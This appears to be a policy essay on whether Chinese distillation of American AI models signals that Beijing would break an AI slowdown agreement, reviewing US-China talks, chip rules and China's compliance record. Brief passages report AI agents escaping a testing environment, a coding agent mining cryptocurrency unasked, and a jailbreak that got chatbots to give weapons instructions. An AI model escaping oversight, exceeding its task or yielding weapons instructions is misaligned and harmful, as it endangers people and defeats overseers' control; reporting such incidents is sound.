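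Chinese companies and officials also expect the most dangerous systems to arrive later than many American developers do. Those developers believe that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that people lose control of the process. Chinese companies are working on self-improving AI too, but Chan says they consider this point a long way off, because they have less computing power and progress more slowly. For a government that believes this, slowing AI development would mean giving up growth now to prevent something it doesn't expect for years.

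One weakness in that reasoning is that China's best models are only about seven months behind America's. If the American developers are right about their own systems, China may not have many more years than America does. China's shortage of chips could widen the gap, but most of the disagreement must still be about when such systems will arrive anywhere, and better evidence on that could change minds in Beijing.

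China's suspicion that a slowdown would preserve America's lead may be harder to remove. China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in areas where it thinks it is behind, according to the Hindustan Times, and it worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext for keeping it behind. It is wary of rules that wouldn't bind American companies and wants an equal say in what counts as a threat. Chinese officials also see the United States as the main source of danger. In September China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

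### Chinese arguments for cooperation

Beijing has nevertheless begun to take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. Xi mentioned it in July. After OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped their testing environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control". China had its own scare when Alibaba disclosed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being asked.

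Xue Lan, who heads China's state expert committee on AI, recently told state media that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. This is close to the speed limits that Amodei asked Congress to set. Xue was not speaking for the government or accepting a treaty, but a negotiator could reasonably start with this idea when looking for a limit that both countries might accept. It wouldn't require China to give up ordinary progress.

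Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a comprehensive agreement is probably the wrong place to begin. He would start with narrower worries that both countries share, such as frontier models and agents that escape control. Ten days after the May summit, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomed the meeting for making discussion of AI more pragmatic. Fudan also attacked America's campaign against distillation that month, so at least some Chinese academics see no contradiction between rejecting the accusations and wanting to cooperate.

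Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan, was less hopeful before the September summit. He expected each country to take some safety steps of its own and perhaps share more information, but thought concrete joint steps might come only after "some accident or crisis".

### The November chip rule

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States made public a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

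Suppliers now need a licence to send the chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and linked data centres are counted together, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far less computing power than a company would need to train a leading model. The rule also covers chips that a data centre installed earlier if it now starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

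Suppliers also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the two main rental locations, Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for American companies.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced that the rule would stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions, and did not give copying as a reason. The bureau also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split within the government. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was both promoting AI talks with China and responsible for a rule that would slow China's AI development but not America's. This gives Beijing a clear example of what it already suspects.

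China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, but the meeting went ahead, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). In the article, He Weiwen, of a Beijing think tank, says the two sides must manage their differences over the rule to stop relations from getting worse. If Trump and Bessent are right about what Xi agreed to, the rule did not prevent that agreement either.

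### Did the dispute over copying block an agreement?

The best evidence that the copying dispute affected the talks comes from September. American officials had wanted at least one round of dedicated AI talks before Xi's visit, and a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. The Hindustan Times reports that hopes for an ambitious outcome began to fade with the accusations of 8 September. Instead, the two sides discussed AI during trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and the published summit outcomes did not include a working group.

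But the accusations did not stop the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but offered constructive discussions on AI in the same statement. Less than two weeks later, the two teams had held exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive. The agreement on the incident channel followed within days. Contacts had also continued after the White House memo in April and Bessent's threat in July.

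Even before the September accusations, the AI talks faced other obstacles and had been delayed many times. The talks in 2024 achieved little, partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters while the Chinese wanted a broader conversation. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, so it is hard for Washington to know whom to negotiate with. American veterans of the 2024 talks also complain that Chinese officials tend to repeat prepared statements. Beijing was reluctant to commit until America clarified what it wanted, and the Trump administration was divided about that.

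China had also often asked for easier access to chips as a condition for talking about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government told the Hindustan Times that this condition may no longer be necessary, because Chinese companies have released so many impressive models since April. If American models helped to train some of those, the copying may have made Beijing slightly more willing to talk.

The talks may also have influenced how Washington responded to the copying, since it reportedly held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing.

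The dispute probably made an already modest agreement slightly weaker. It does not explain the lack of a slowdown agreement, because Trump had rejected the idea for his own reasons and Beijing had its own objections. It is harder to say whether the dispute would block one in future. An incident channel requires very little trust, since a country gives up almost nothing if the other side fails to use it. Under a slowdown agreement, a country could lose its lead if the other side cheated, so the argument about false accounts, which negotiators could set aside in September, might matter much more.

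## Does copying show that China would break an AI agreement?

Copying is only weak evidence that China would break an AI agreement, because Beijing never promised to stop the copying. Chinese companies have copied American models because they badly want to catch up, and Beijing has apparently done little to prevent it. There are better reasons to doubt that China would comply, and most people who expect it to cheat rely on those.

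### Who makes the argument

One argument is that a country whose companies cheat American ones would cheat on a treaty too, but hardly anyone prominent seems to make it explicitly. More often, people mention the copying alongside their distrust of Beijing and leave the reader to connect the two.

In a Fox News interview, David Sacks contrasted AI with the nuclear tensions of the Cold War, according to the Associated Press. Adapting Ronald Reagan's "trust, but verify", he said "we don't have trust and we can't verify", and concluded that America should not "hand the whole ball game to China". He doesn't argue that China's copying shows it would break an AI agreement.

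Sacks knows about the copying. In early 2025 he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. But in July 2026 he objected to calling Chinese open-weight models tainted based on unproven allegations, because American developers build on those models, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). It would be odd for him to base his distrust of Beijing on the same allegations. He also seems open to some deals with China. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, from May, he thought limited talks worthwhile and cited Joe Biden's understanding with Xi on nuclear weapons.

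Chris McGuire comes closest to making this argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council. He writes that Beijing wants to close the gap and is therefore running "an aggressive campaign to steal U.S. AI technology", which he says includes chip smuggling and distillation. He later says that China is very unlikely to accept meaningful limits on its AI and unlikely to keep to them if it did. In his view, China's wish to catch up explains both the copying and the expected cheating. When he judges how well China keeps its word, he cites its record on arms control.

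The House China committee has used the harshest language in Congress, with a report calling the Chinese companies' conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed", according to ASIS International. But the committee concludes that America isn't deterring China effectively, which is an argument for tougher penalties and not necessarily against a treaty. Some people who believe the charge of theft are also willing to negotiate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and the senior State Department official Jacob Helberg all made such accusations in July, Axios reports. Bessent has since promoted AI talks with China.

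Many people distrust Beijing for reasons that would remain if no Chinese company had ever distilled anything:

- American officials allege that China sends spies to informal talks between academics and retired officials, according to the Hindustan Times.
- Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, from China's handling of Covid-19, that Beijing would shut the door after a serious AI incident instead of sharing what had happened.
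- In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how the superpowers had slowly built up nuclear coordination. The reply was, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists take a similar view of arms control.

These concern how Chinese officials behave and what they think of agreements, so they are more directly relevant to a treaty than anything Moonshot did with Claude.

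### What Beijing knew and allowed

Set out in full, the argument from copying has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Chinese companies copy American models against the owners' rules.
2. The Chinese government knows this and allows it.
3. A government that allows this would also break its own commitments.
4. Nobody would see the breach.
5. So an agreement would bind only America.

At least some Chinese companies probably copied American models against the owners' rules. It is much less clear what the Chinese government knew. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI claim only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns. In its April memo, the White House likewise accused only entities "principally based in China", according to WYSU (2026). Writers often miss this distinction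 between Chinese entities and the government. A month after the memo, for example, Williams wrote in The Spectator that the White House had accused Beijing itself.

Mahmood makes the much stronger claim that the Communist Party's national security apparatus supports the companies' campaign. But much of the state support he describes, such as cheap electricity for data centres and vouchers for renting computing power, is for the AI industry in general and would help even a company that had never used Claude. He also says that Linwei Ding worked with Chinese intelligence officers to steal Google's secrets, although the judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were linked to the government.

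One of Anthropic's accusations suggests that Beijing didn't know everything Chinese companies were doing with Claude. According to the Hindustan Times, the customer requests that these companies allegedly relayed to Claude included weapons plans from users in China's armed forces and defence companies. Beijing would not knowingly let its weapons plans go to an American company, though it could still have known about distillation in general.

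Ignorance became a much weaker excuse for Beijing after American officials complained to Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, and weaker still after the public accusations in September. Beijing also has considerable power over its AI companies. Chan explains that it tests most new public models before release. According to Williams, it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, and stopped the two founders from leaving the country. Mahmood cites a report that DeepSeek's researchers had to hand in their passports.

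The Chinese government could at least make copying harder. The House committee found vendors openly reselling accounts for American models on Taobao, a shopping site that Alibaba owns. The most popular listings showed 50,000 transactions. The government polices the internet closely enough that it could close those shops. So by now Beijing almost certainly knows about the copying and could do much to reduce it. No public report shows it punishing a company for distillation.

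However, Washington also tolerates distillation by American companies such as xAI, and the House bill would not apply to them. Washington has also given Beijing little reason to stop tolerating distillation by Chinese companies. In September, NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that the administration had held off on sanctioning the Chinese companies, partly because China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

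### Other people's rules and one's own promises

No treaty forbids distillation. The closest commitment is probably Xi Jinping's 2015 promise to Barack Obama that China would not conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain, and it is doubtful whether collecting a chatbot's answers counts as such theft. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that discussions of distillation often take for granted that it is theft. People who assume this can easily conclude that a country that copies AI models would also break treaties.

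A Chinese company that lies to Anthropic breaks Anthropic's terms, which the Chinese government never accepted. According to the Trivium China Podcast, Beijing now argues that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice. Even if that argument is wrong, ignoring someone else's rule is different from breaking a promise.

Governments have often tolerated the copying of foreign work without breaking their agreements. The United States gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, and American publishers reprinted Charles Dickens without paying him. In 1842, while Dickens was touring America and complaining about this, Britain and the United States negotiated the treaty that settled the border of Maine, and both countries kept it. This is one old case, and it shows only that a government that tolerates copying can still keep a treaty.

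Copying also differs from a slowdown agreement in that it benefits Chinese companies. A company that distils Claude gets better training data, whereas an agreement would require Beijing to make its companies progress more slowly than they could. People who think copying shows that China would break an agreement can reply that if Beijing won't restrain its companies from a practice that gains them perhaps half a year, it is even less likely to hold them back from the most powerful technology of the century.

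That is a good reply, but Beijing does sometimes give up useful things for its own reasons. The United States has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing has avoided them to build up its own chip industry, according to NDTV. Chinese developers were short of compute at the time. So the government can hold back its AI companies, but it is harder to know whether it would want to do so for a slowdown.

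China may not want to slow AI development, because its officials, Chan reports, seem to think AI is still a long way from escaping human control. If they signed an agreement anyway, to please Washington or to get more chips, they would have little reason of their own to keep it. This seems a more serious worry than the copying, and it would apply even if every Chinese company had obeyed Anthropic's terms.

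The copying does raise doubt about how well China would enforce an agreement. The proxy services that resell Claude get around both Chinese and American restrictions, according to SecureWorld. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that researchers used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier to get chatbots from DeepSeek and Alibaba to give instructions for making weapons. DeepSeek had been praised as coming from the most regulated AI company in the world. Even if Beijing signed a slowdown agreement sincerely, it might enforce it badly, especially where its regulators have little experience.

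### Would only America be bound?

The copying doesn't show that a breach would go undetected. American companies noticed the distillation, though sometimes only after millions of exchanges, because it took place on their own servers. A secret training run on chips in China would not appear in Anthropic's logs. Sacks is talking about that kind of breach, so whether his claim is right depends on what inspectors, satellites and intelligence agencies could detect.

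If China broke an agreement without being detected, America would not be bound by it forever. Arms-control treaties usually let a party withdraw, and an AI agreement could let either side resume development if the other refused an inspection. But America could still lose months before it became suspicious, which might matter a great deal because its lead is about seven months.

Chinese officials could use the same argument to conclude that America would not keep an AI treaty. Lingua Sinica, which is sceptical of Beijing's claims about AI safety, notes that many frontier AI companies have abandoned safety commitments they made at international summits. Those companies are not the American government, so this would be a poor inference, but it has the same form as inferring from DeepSeek's conduct that Beijing would break an agreement.

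### An illustration with numbers

The copying should change few minds about whether China would break an AI agreement. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, its weight depends on how much more likely a state that would break an agreement is to copy American AI than a state that would keep one.

odds after = odds before × P(copying | keeps agreements) / P(copying | breaks agreements)

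The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Someone who thinks the two kinds equally likely starts with odds of 1. Companies in a state that keeps its agreements would still find distillation cheap, useful and rarely punished, so say there is an 80% chance that they would copy. For a state that breaks its agreements, say 95%. The new odds are:

1 × 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84

The probability that China would comply falls only from 50% to about 46%. A person who started at 80% would end at 77%, and one who started at 20% would end at 17%. They would still disagree almost as much as before, so their disagreement must come from something other than the copying.

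The result depends on the assumed 80% chance that a state that keeps its agreements would copy. That chance would have to be only about 32% for copying to lower our belief that China would keep an agreement from 50% to 25%. Such a low figure is hard to defend when American companies distil one another's models too. But using false accounts on such a scale may be rarer than distillation itself, and if we lower the 80% to 60% for that reason, belief falls to 39%.

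Beijing's tolerance of the copying should also count as evidence. Suppose that, once its companies were copying, a state that keeps agreements would have a 70% chance of letting them continue after complaints, and a state that breaks agreements would have a 90% chance. Combined with the original figures for copying, this puts the probability that China would break an agreement at 40%.

The table compares the copying with evidence that would matter more. All the probabilities are again invented, and each row starts afresh from 50%.

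| Evidence | Chance if China keeps agreements | Chance if China breaks agreements | Belief in compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies distil without permission | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Chinese officials ordered the campaigns | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| Officials deceived inspectors under an earlier agreement | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| Beijing promised to stop the copying and then did | 50% | 15% | 77% |

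Evidence of official orders could come from internal messages, budgets or a defector. For the last row, a fall in copying would not be enough by itself. Anthropic reported a large fall in October, but credited its own defences. Beijing would have to promise to close proxy services or punish a company, and then do it. China's record under earlier agreements matters more than distillation, because in those cases China had made promises that it could keep or break.

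More copying of the same kind would hardly change the result. Anthropic's later count for Alibaba was much larger, which makes the campaign more serious commercially, but a state that keeps its agreements could have a company that copies on either scale. Qian argues that Americans who fear losing a race to China tend to overreact to selective evidence that confirms this fear. It is easy to overreact in this way to exact counts of fraudulent accounts.

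The calculation is crude because it treats honesty as a fixed trait. Whether a country complies also depends on what it would gain by cheating and what would happen if it were caught. McGuire accepts this. He thinks China would break an agreement today, but expects it would be far more likely to comply if it feared that an America with much better AI would detect and punish cheating.

### Leverage or a motive to cheat?

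Whether China depends on America may be a more useful question than whether China is honest. On one reading, the copying shows that it does, which gives Washington leverage. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if it couldn't follow American developers so closely.

People who want to use this leverage disagree about how. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI to get a mutual deal. Such a threat works only if Washington would relent once China complied. McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks. He would tighten them until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24, and expects China would then want limits on American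 AI badly enough to accept limits on its own.

Distillation gives Washington little to bargain with, because American companies are already trying to stop it and would keep trying whatever Beijing signed. Chips give Washington more leverage, since the government decides who gets an export licence. But China also has leverage, because American weapons need its rare earths and American data centres use many Chinese components, as NDTV reports. Sinocism's podcast *Sharp China* calls Amodei's plan to force China to comply with a slowdown misguided.

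The copying can also be read as a sign that China would have a strong motive to cheat, since its companies go to such lengths to catch up. Just Security cites an American intelligence assessment that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A government with that aim would be tempted to break an agreement that kept it in second place. The United States would also be tempted if it thought China was about to overtake it.

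A country won't necessarily act on a strong motive. ByteDance decided to stop distilling, reportedly in part to avoid angering the White House. This suggests that at least some Chinese companies will give up an advantage when keeping it looks too risky. The penalties in an agreement would need to have the same effect.

Both readings could be right, in which case the terms of an agreement would matter more than China's character. Beijing would have less reason to cheat on an agreement that let China catch up to a common limit than on one that froze America's lead. Letting China catch up would eventually require America to give up its lead, which Amodei, McGuire and Sacks all want to keep.

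## How has China kept earlier agreements?

China's record is mixed. It has usually complied with formal rulings against it, and it ended a serious breach of the treaty that protects the ozone layer soon after scientists exposed the breach. But it bought far less than it promised in its 2020 trade deal with the United States, and American officials say it broke a 2015 promise to stop commercial hacking. Unlike the copying of American models, these cases show how Beijing treats its own promises, but there are too few of them for a confident forecast.

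### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

The closest precedent is the promise Xi Jinping and Barack Obama made in September 2015, because it also concerned American know-how. Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets or other confidential business information for commercial gain.

The pledge allowed both governments to go on hacking for national security. It also didn't cover bribing an employee, or theft by hackers whose activities the government didn't know about. Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, so by his account only China had anything to give up. The two sides did not agree to any inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, they planned talks twice a year to review how well each answered the other's requests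 for help with hacking cases.

Nine months later, the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report on 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. The groups had broken into networks 262 times since early 2013, including 182 times in the United States. FireEye recorded more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China seemed to be keeping its word.

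FireEye was more cautious because the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It offered three other explanations. Xi was reorganising the army, which put hacking under central control and made it harder for officers to use state resources for their own ends. Security companies had publicly exposed several Chinese operations. The United States had also indicted five Chinese army officers in May 2014 and was reportedly preparing sanctions just before Xi's visit.

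The hackers may also have become harder to catch. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, and what it found depended partly on who its customers were. It described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated".

If American pressure caused the fall, the pledge may mostly have recorded a decision Beijing had already begun to carry out. That would still be mildly encouraging for an AI agreement, since it would mean the threat of punishment changed what China did.

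Thirteen groups went on breaking into companies in America, Europe and Japan after the pledge, but it is very hard to tell from outside whether they violated it, because that depends on why they took the data. One group collected files on navigation software, which could help an army or a manufacturer. FireEye said it could not classify such cases with confidence without seeing how the thieves used the data.

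By 2018 American officials had concluded that China was breaking its 2015 promise. The US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, reported in March that Chinese hacking of American companies had continued, and in November that it seemed to have become more frequent and sophisticated. In December the Justice Department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong with a hacking campaign that ran from about 2006 to 2018. It said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security and stolen data from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. The deputy attorney general said the campaign violated the 2015 promise. China denied the charges, and neither man has stood trial.

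Another indictment, from October 2018, accused Chinese intelligence officers and hackers of stealing designs for aircraft engines. It is weak evidence that China broke its pledge, because most of the hacking took place before China made it.

In one case, unlike Linwei Ding's, American prosecutors proved in court that a Chinese official was behind an attempted theft. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation in 2017 and tried to get secrets about the company's engines. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American jury convicted him in 2021. But Xu worked mainly by recruiting employees, and the pledge covered only theft by computer.

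Commercial hacking probably fell for two or three years and then partly rebounded. The American claim that it rebounded comes largely from officials who were building a case for tariffs, though the Zhu and Zhang indictment describes particular intrusions in some detail. The pledge gave Washington no way to determine whether hacking had rebounded.

### The Phase One trade deal

In January 2020 Donald Trump signed the Phase One trade deal with China. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate. According to The Wire China (2022), this meant buying $502.4 billion, and China bought $288.8 billion, or 57%. That was $13.6 billion less than the $302.4 billion it would have bought at the 2017 rate.

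Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who tracked the purchases, said that China had bought none of the extra $200 billion (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's trade deal with China*, 2022). But he told The Diplomat (2022) that the target had been unrealistic from the start. Fox Business' *China stiffed US on Trump Phase 1 trade agreement* cites the pandemic and the trade war as major causes of the shortfall. Most of the tariffs on both sides stayed in place, which made American goods more expensive in China. Bown calculated that American exports to China would probably have been 19% higher without the trade war and the deal (FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal*).

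The shortfall is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than its size suggests. A government acting in good faith would probably have missed the target too, though perhaps by less. Still, Beijing was willing to sign a promise it had little chance of keeping, which is a reason to prefer limits that each side can clearly meet.

Anyone could see from public trade statistics that the purchases were falling short. The deal let a dissatisfied party impose penalties such as tariffs after a period of talks, but the United States already had tariffs in place and did not use this procedure during the shortfall.

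China complied better with the intellectual-property chapter, at least in the laws it passed. China promised to make trade secret cases easier to win, to strengthen patents on medicines and to punish counterfeiting more severely. By the end of 2020 it had amended its patent, copyright and criminal laws. It had already done some of the work in 2019, when a change to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law made it easier for a company to prove that someone had stolen its secrets. A separate chapter forbade China to pressure foreign companies into handing over technology.

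American officials acknowledged the new laws but kept complaining about how China enforced them. In October 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into whether China had kept its Phase One promises, including those on intellectual property and technology transfer. American officials can easily check the text of a law, but it is much harder for them to find out whether a local official has privately told a foreign company that sharing its designs would help its application.

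### The World Trade Organization

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, after promising to change many laws and open many markets. Other members have brought roughly 50 cases against it. When China loses, it usually changes the measure the judges objected to, often close to the deadline. In 2014, for example, it lost a case over its limits on rare earth exports, and by May 2015 it had removed the quotas and export taxes.

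People who think China complies well point to cases like this. They add that the United States has ignored some rulings against it. In 2019, for example, WTO arbitrators allowed China to retaliate against about $3.6 billion of American trade a year because the United States had not corrected its method of calculating certain tariffs.

The less favourable reading is that China obeys rulings but keeps its advantage in other ways. A 2012 ruling on payment cards is an example. China had agreed to open this business to foreign companies by the end of 2006. It changed its rules after losing the case, but no foreign network had a licence to process payments in yuan until American Express got one in 2020. By then Chinese companies dominated the market.

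WTO rulings also don't require compensation for past harm. A country that loses a case only has to stop, so it can benefit from breaking the rules for the several years a case takes. Some practices are difficult to bring before judges at all. When China joined, it promised not to make foreign investors hand over technology, but the US Trade Representative concluded in 2018 that officials had done so through informal pressure. That same year, the United States challenged China's written rules on technology licences. China changed several of them in 2019 and the United States let the case lapse, but the complaint about informal pressure remained.

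Both readings fit the evidence. China has fairly reliably complied with rulings that named a specific measure, but it has been much less reliable in keeping promises about how officials would behave.

### CFC-11: a breach that air samples revealed

The best-documented breach involved CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone and is a powerful greenhouse gas. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010.

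China joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, in 1991. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that China met its targets on time with help from a fund that industrialised countries pay for, and that it has received more from this fund than any other country. Meeting the targets required substantial changes, since China was the world's largest producer of these chemicals.

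Two networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. The gas breaks down slowly, at a rate scientists know fairly well, so they can work out how much people are emitting from how fast its concentration falls. After 2010, old foam and equipment should have been the only remaining source, so the concentration should have fallen faster. Instead, from about 2013, it fell about half as fast as before. In May 2018 scientists published an estimate that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year and suggested that the source was new production, probably in East Asia.

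Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published *Blowing It* (2018). Its investigators had bought and tested chemicals in China and talked to company executives. They found eighteen companies in ten provinces using CFC-11, and the executives said this was common practice.

Rigby, Park and colleagues then located much of the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). Two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them. The scientists used weather data and computer models to trace the air mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as they explained in Dialogue Earth. Eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60% of the increase worldwide, according to Science News' *Emissions of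 a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Nobody has located the rest, because the stations can't detect emissions from large parts of the world.

The table shows emissions in thousands of tonnes a year. The figures come from *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) by NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the breach | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
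| 2014–2017, during it (world figure includes 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019, after exposure | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Production of CFC-11 was much larger than emissions, since most of the gas stays in the foam and leaks out over decades. By 2019, products in eastern China held an estimated 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates total illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. According to NOAA, the damage to the ozone layer will probably be limited if illegal production does not resume.

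Companies used the banned chemical CFC-11 because the legal substitute had become more expensive as China began to phase it out too. One company representative told investigators that the substitute cost 1,000 yuan (then about $150) a tonne more than CFC-11, according to the Cooling Post. Another said that contacts in the local environment office warned his company before inspections.

Foam is also difficult to regulate. Yang explains that China had concentrated legal production of these chemicals in about 50 companies, which it inspected often, but a great many small companies made foam. Inspectors were not looking for a chemical that China had already banned, and they had neither the equipment nor the procedures to find it.

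China at first disputed the campaigners' findings about illegal CFC-11 production. At a meeting of the protocol's members in July 2018, its delegation complained of "baseless accusations" and said China's own investigation did not match those findings. In the same month, however, the authorities demolished two illegal CFC-11 factories, one of them behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning. By November the delegation had stopped denying the problem and called China's own monitoring "extremely weak", Yang reports. The authorities destroyed a third factory in May 2019. China described the crackdown to the other members in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated.

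Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in the autumn of 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 each. A company that saved 1,000 yuan on each tonne of CFC-11 would recover the average fine after 233 tonnes, so the fines alone were not much of a deterrent. China also put monitors at the factories that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material, and offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for information. It raised the penalties substantially in 2024.

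The three factories had about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 in stock when the authorities found them. That is less than 0.1% of the extra 75,000 tonnes in eastern China's products. The factories could have sold a lot before then, but even so, most producers were probably never publicly identified.

CFC-11 emissions nevertheless fell to their earlier level by 2019. China's crackdown probably explains much of the decline, but perhaps not all. Emissions of chemicals used to make CFC-11 or produced alongside it suggest that production was already falling during 2017 and 2018. Some of the decline may therefore have begun before the scientists published their findings, just as Chinese hacking began to fall before the 2015 pledge.

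Later findings are less reassuring. Members of the Montreal Protocol have been investigating unexpected emissions of HFC-23 since 2022, and China is again a main suspect. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found that the region was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. Carbon tetrachloride has legal industrial uses, so these emissions don't show that anyone has resumed making CFC-11.

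There is no public evidence that China's central government knew about the illegal production, and it acted once scientists had shown the production beyond reasonable doubt. That is encouraging for an AI agreement. But the first publication came about five years after the breach began, which is discouraging because America's lead in AI is only seven months.

### Nuclear tests and other arms control

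China has accepted few limits on its weapons, so it has had few chances to break any. Its stockpile has grown from about 200 nuclear warheads to more than 600, according to American officials cited in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). This growth worries Washington, but it violates no treaty limit because China never agreed to cap its stockpile.

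China signed the 1996 treaty that bans nuclear test explosions, and it says it observes a moratorium on testing. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms-control official, accused it of a secret test on 22 June 2020. He said the Chinese army had hidden its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities, which muffle the shock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this accusation the first direct American one that China had violated its obligations under the treaty.

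The independent evidence is inconclusive. The organisation that monitors the treaty detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. It can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far smaller, so it could not say what caused them. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a signal from the region of China's test site and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Testing inside a cavity in rock like that at the site might make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-tonne test could look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes.

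A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation completely groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again, and DiNanno mentioned that decision just before he accused China. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) points out that the accusation also came a day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired, when Washington was asking for a broader one that included China. American officials therefore had a reason to publicise the accusation, though that does not make it false.

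The U.S. State Department reports each year on how well other countries keep arms control agreements. The 2025 edition of its *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* was the last before the U.S. accused China of a secret nuclear test. It did not mention a Chinese test, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, even though the alleged explosion had happened almost five years earlier. Officials may have kept the intelligence secret or reached their conclusion only later. The 2019 edition said that China had "probably" carried out nuclear weapons-related tests or experiments in 2018, but did not call them a violation. Earlier editions also accused China of breaking a promise from 2000 not to help other countries build missiles that can carry nuclear weapons. China rejects these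 reports as politically motivated, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised one of them for offering little evidence.

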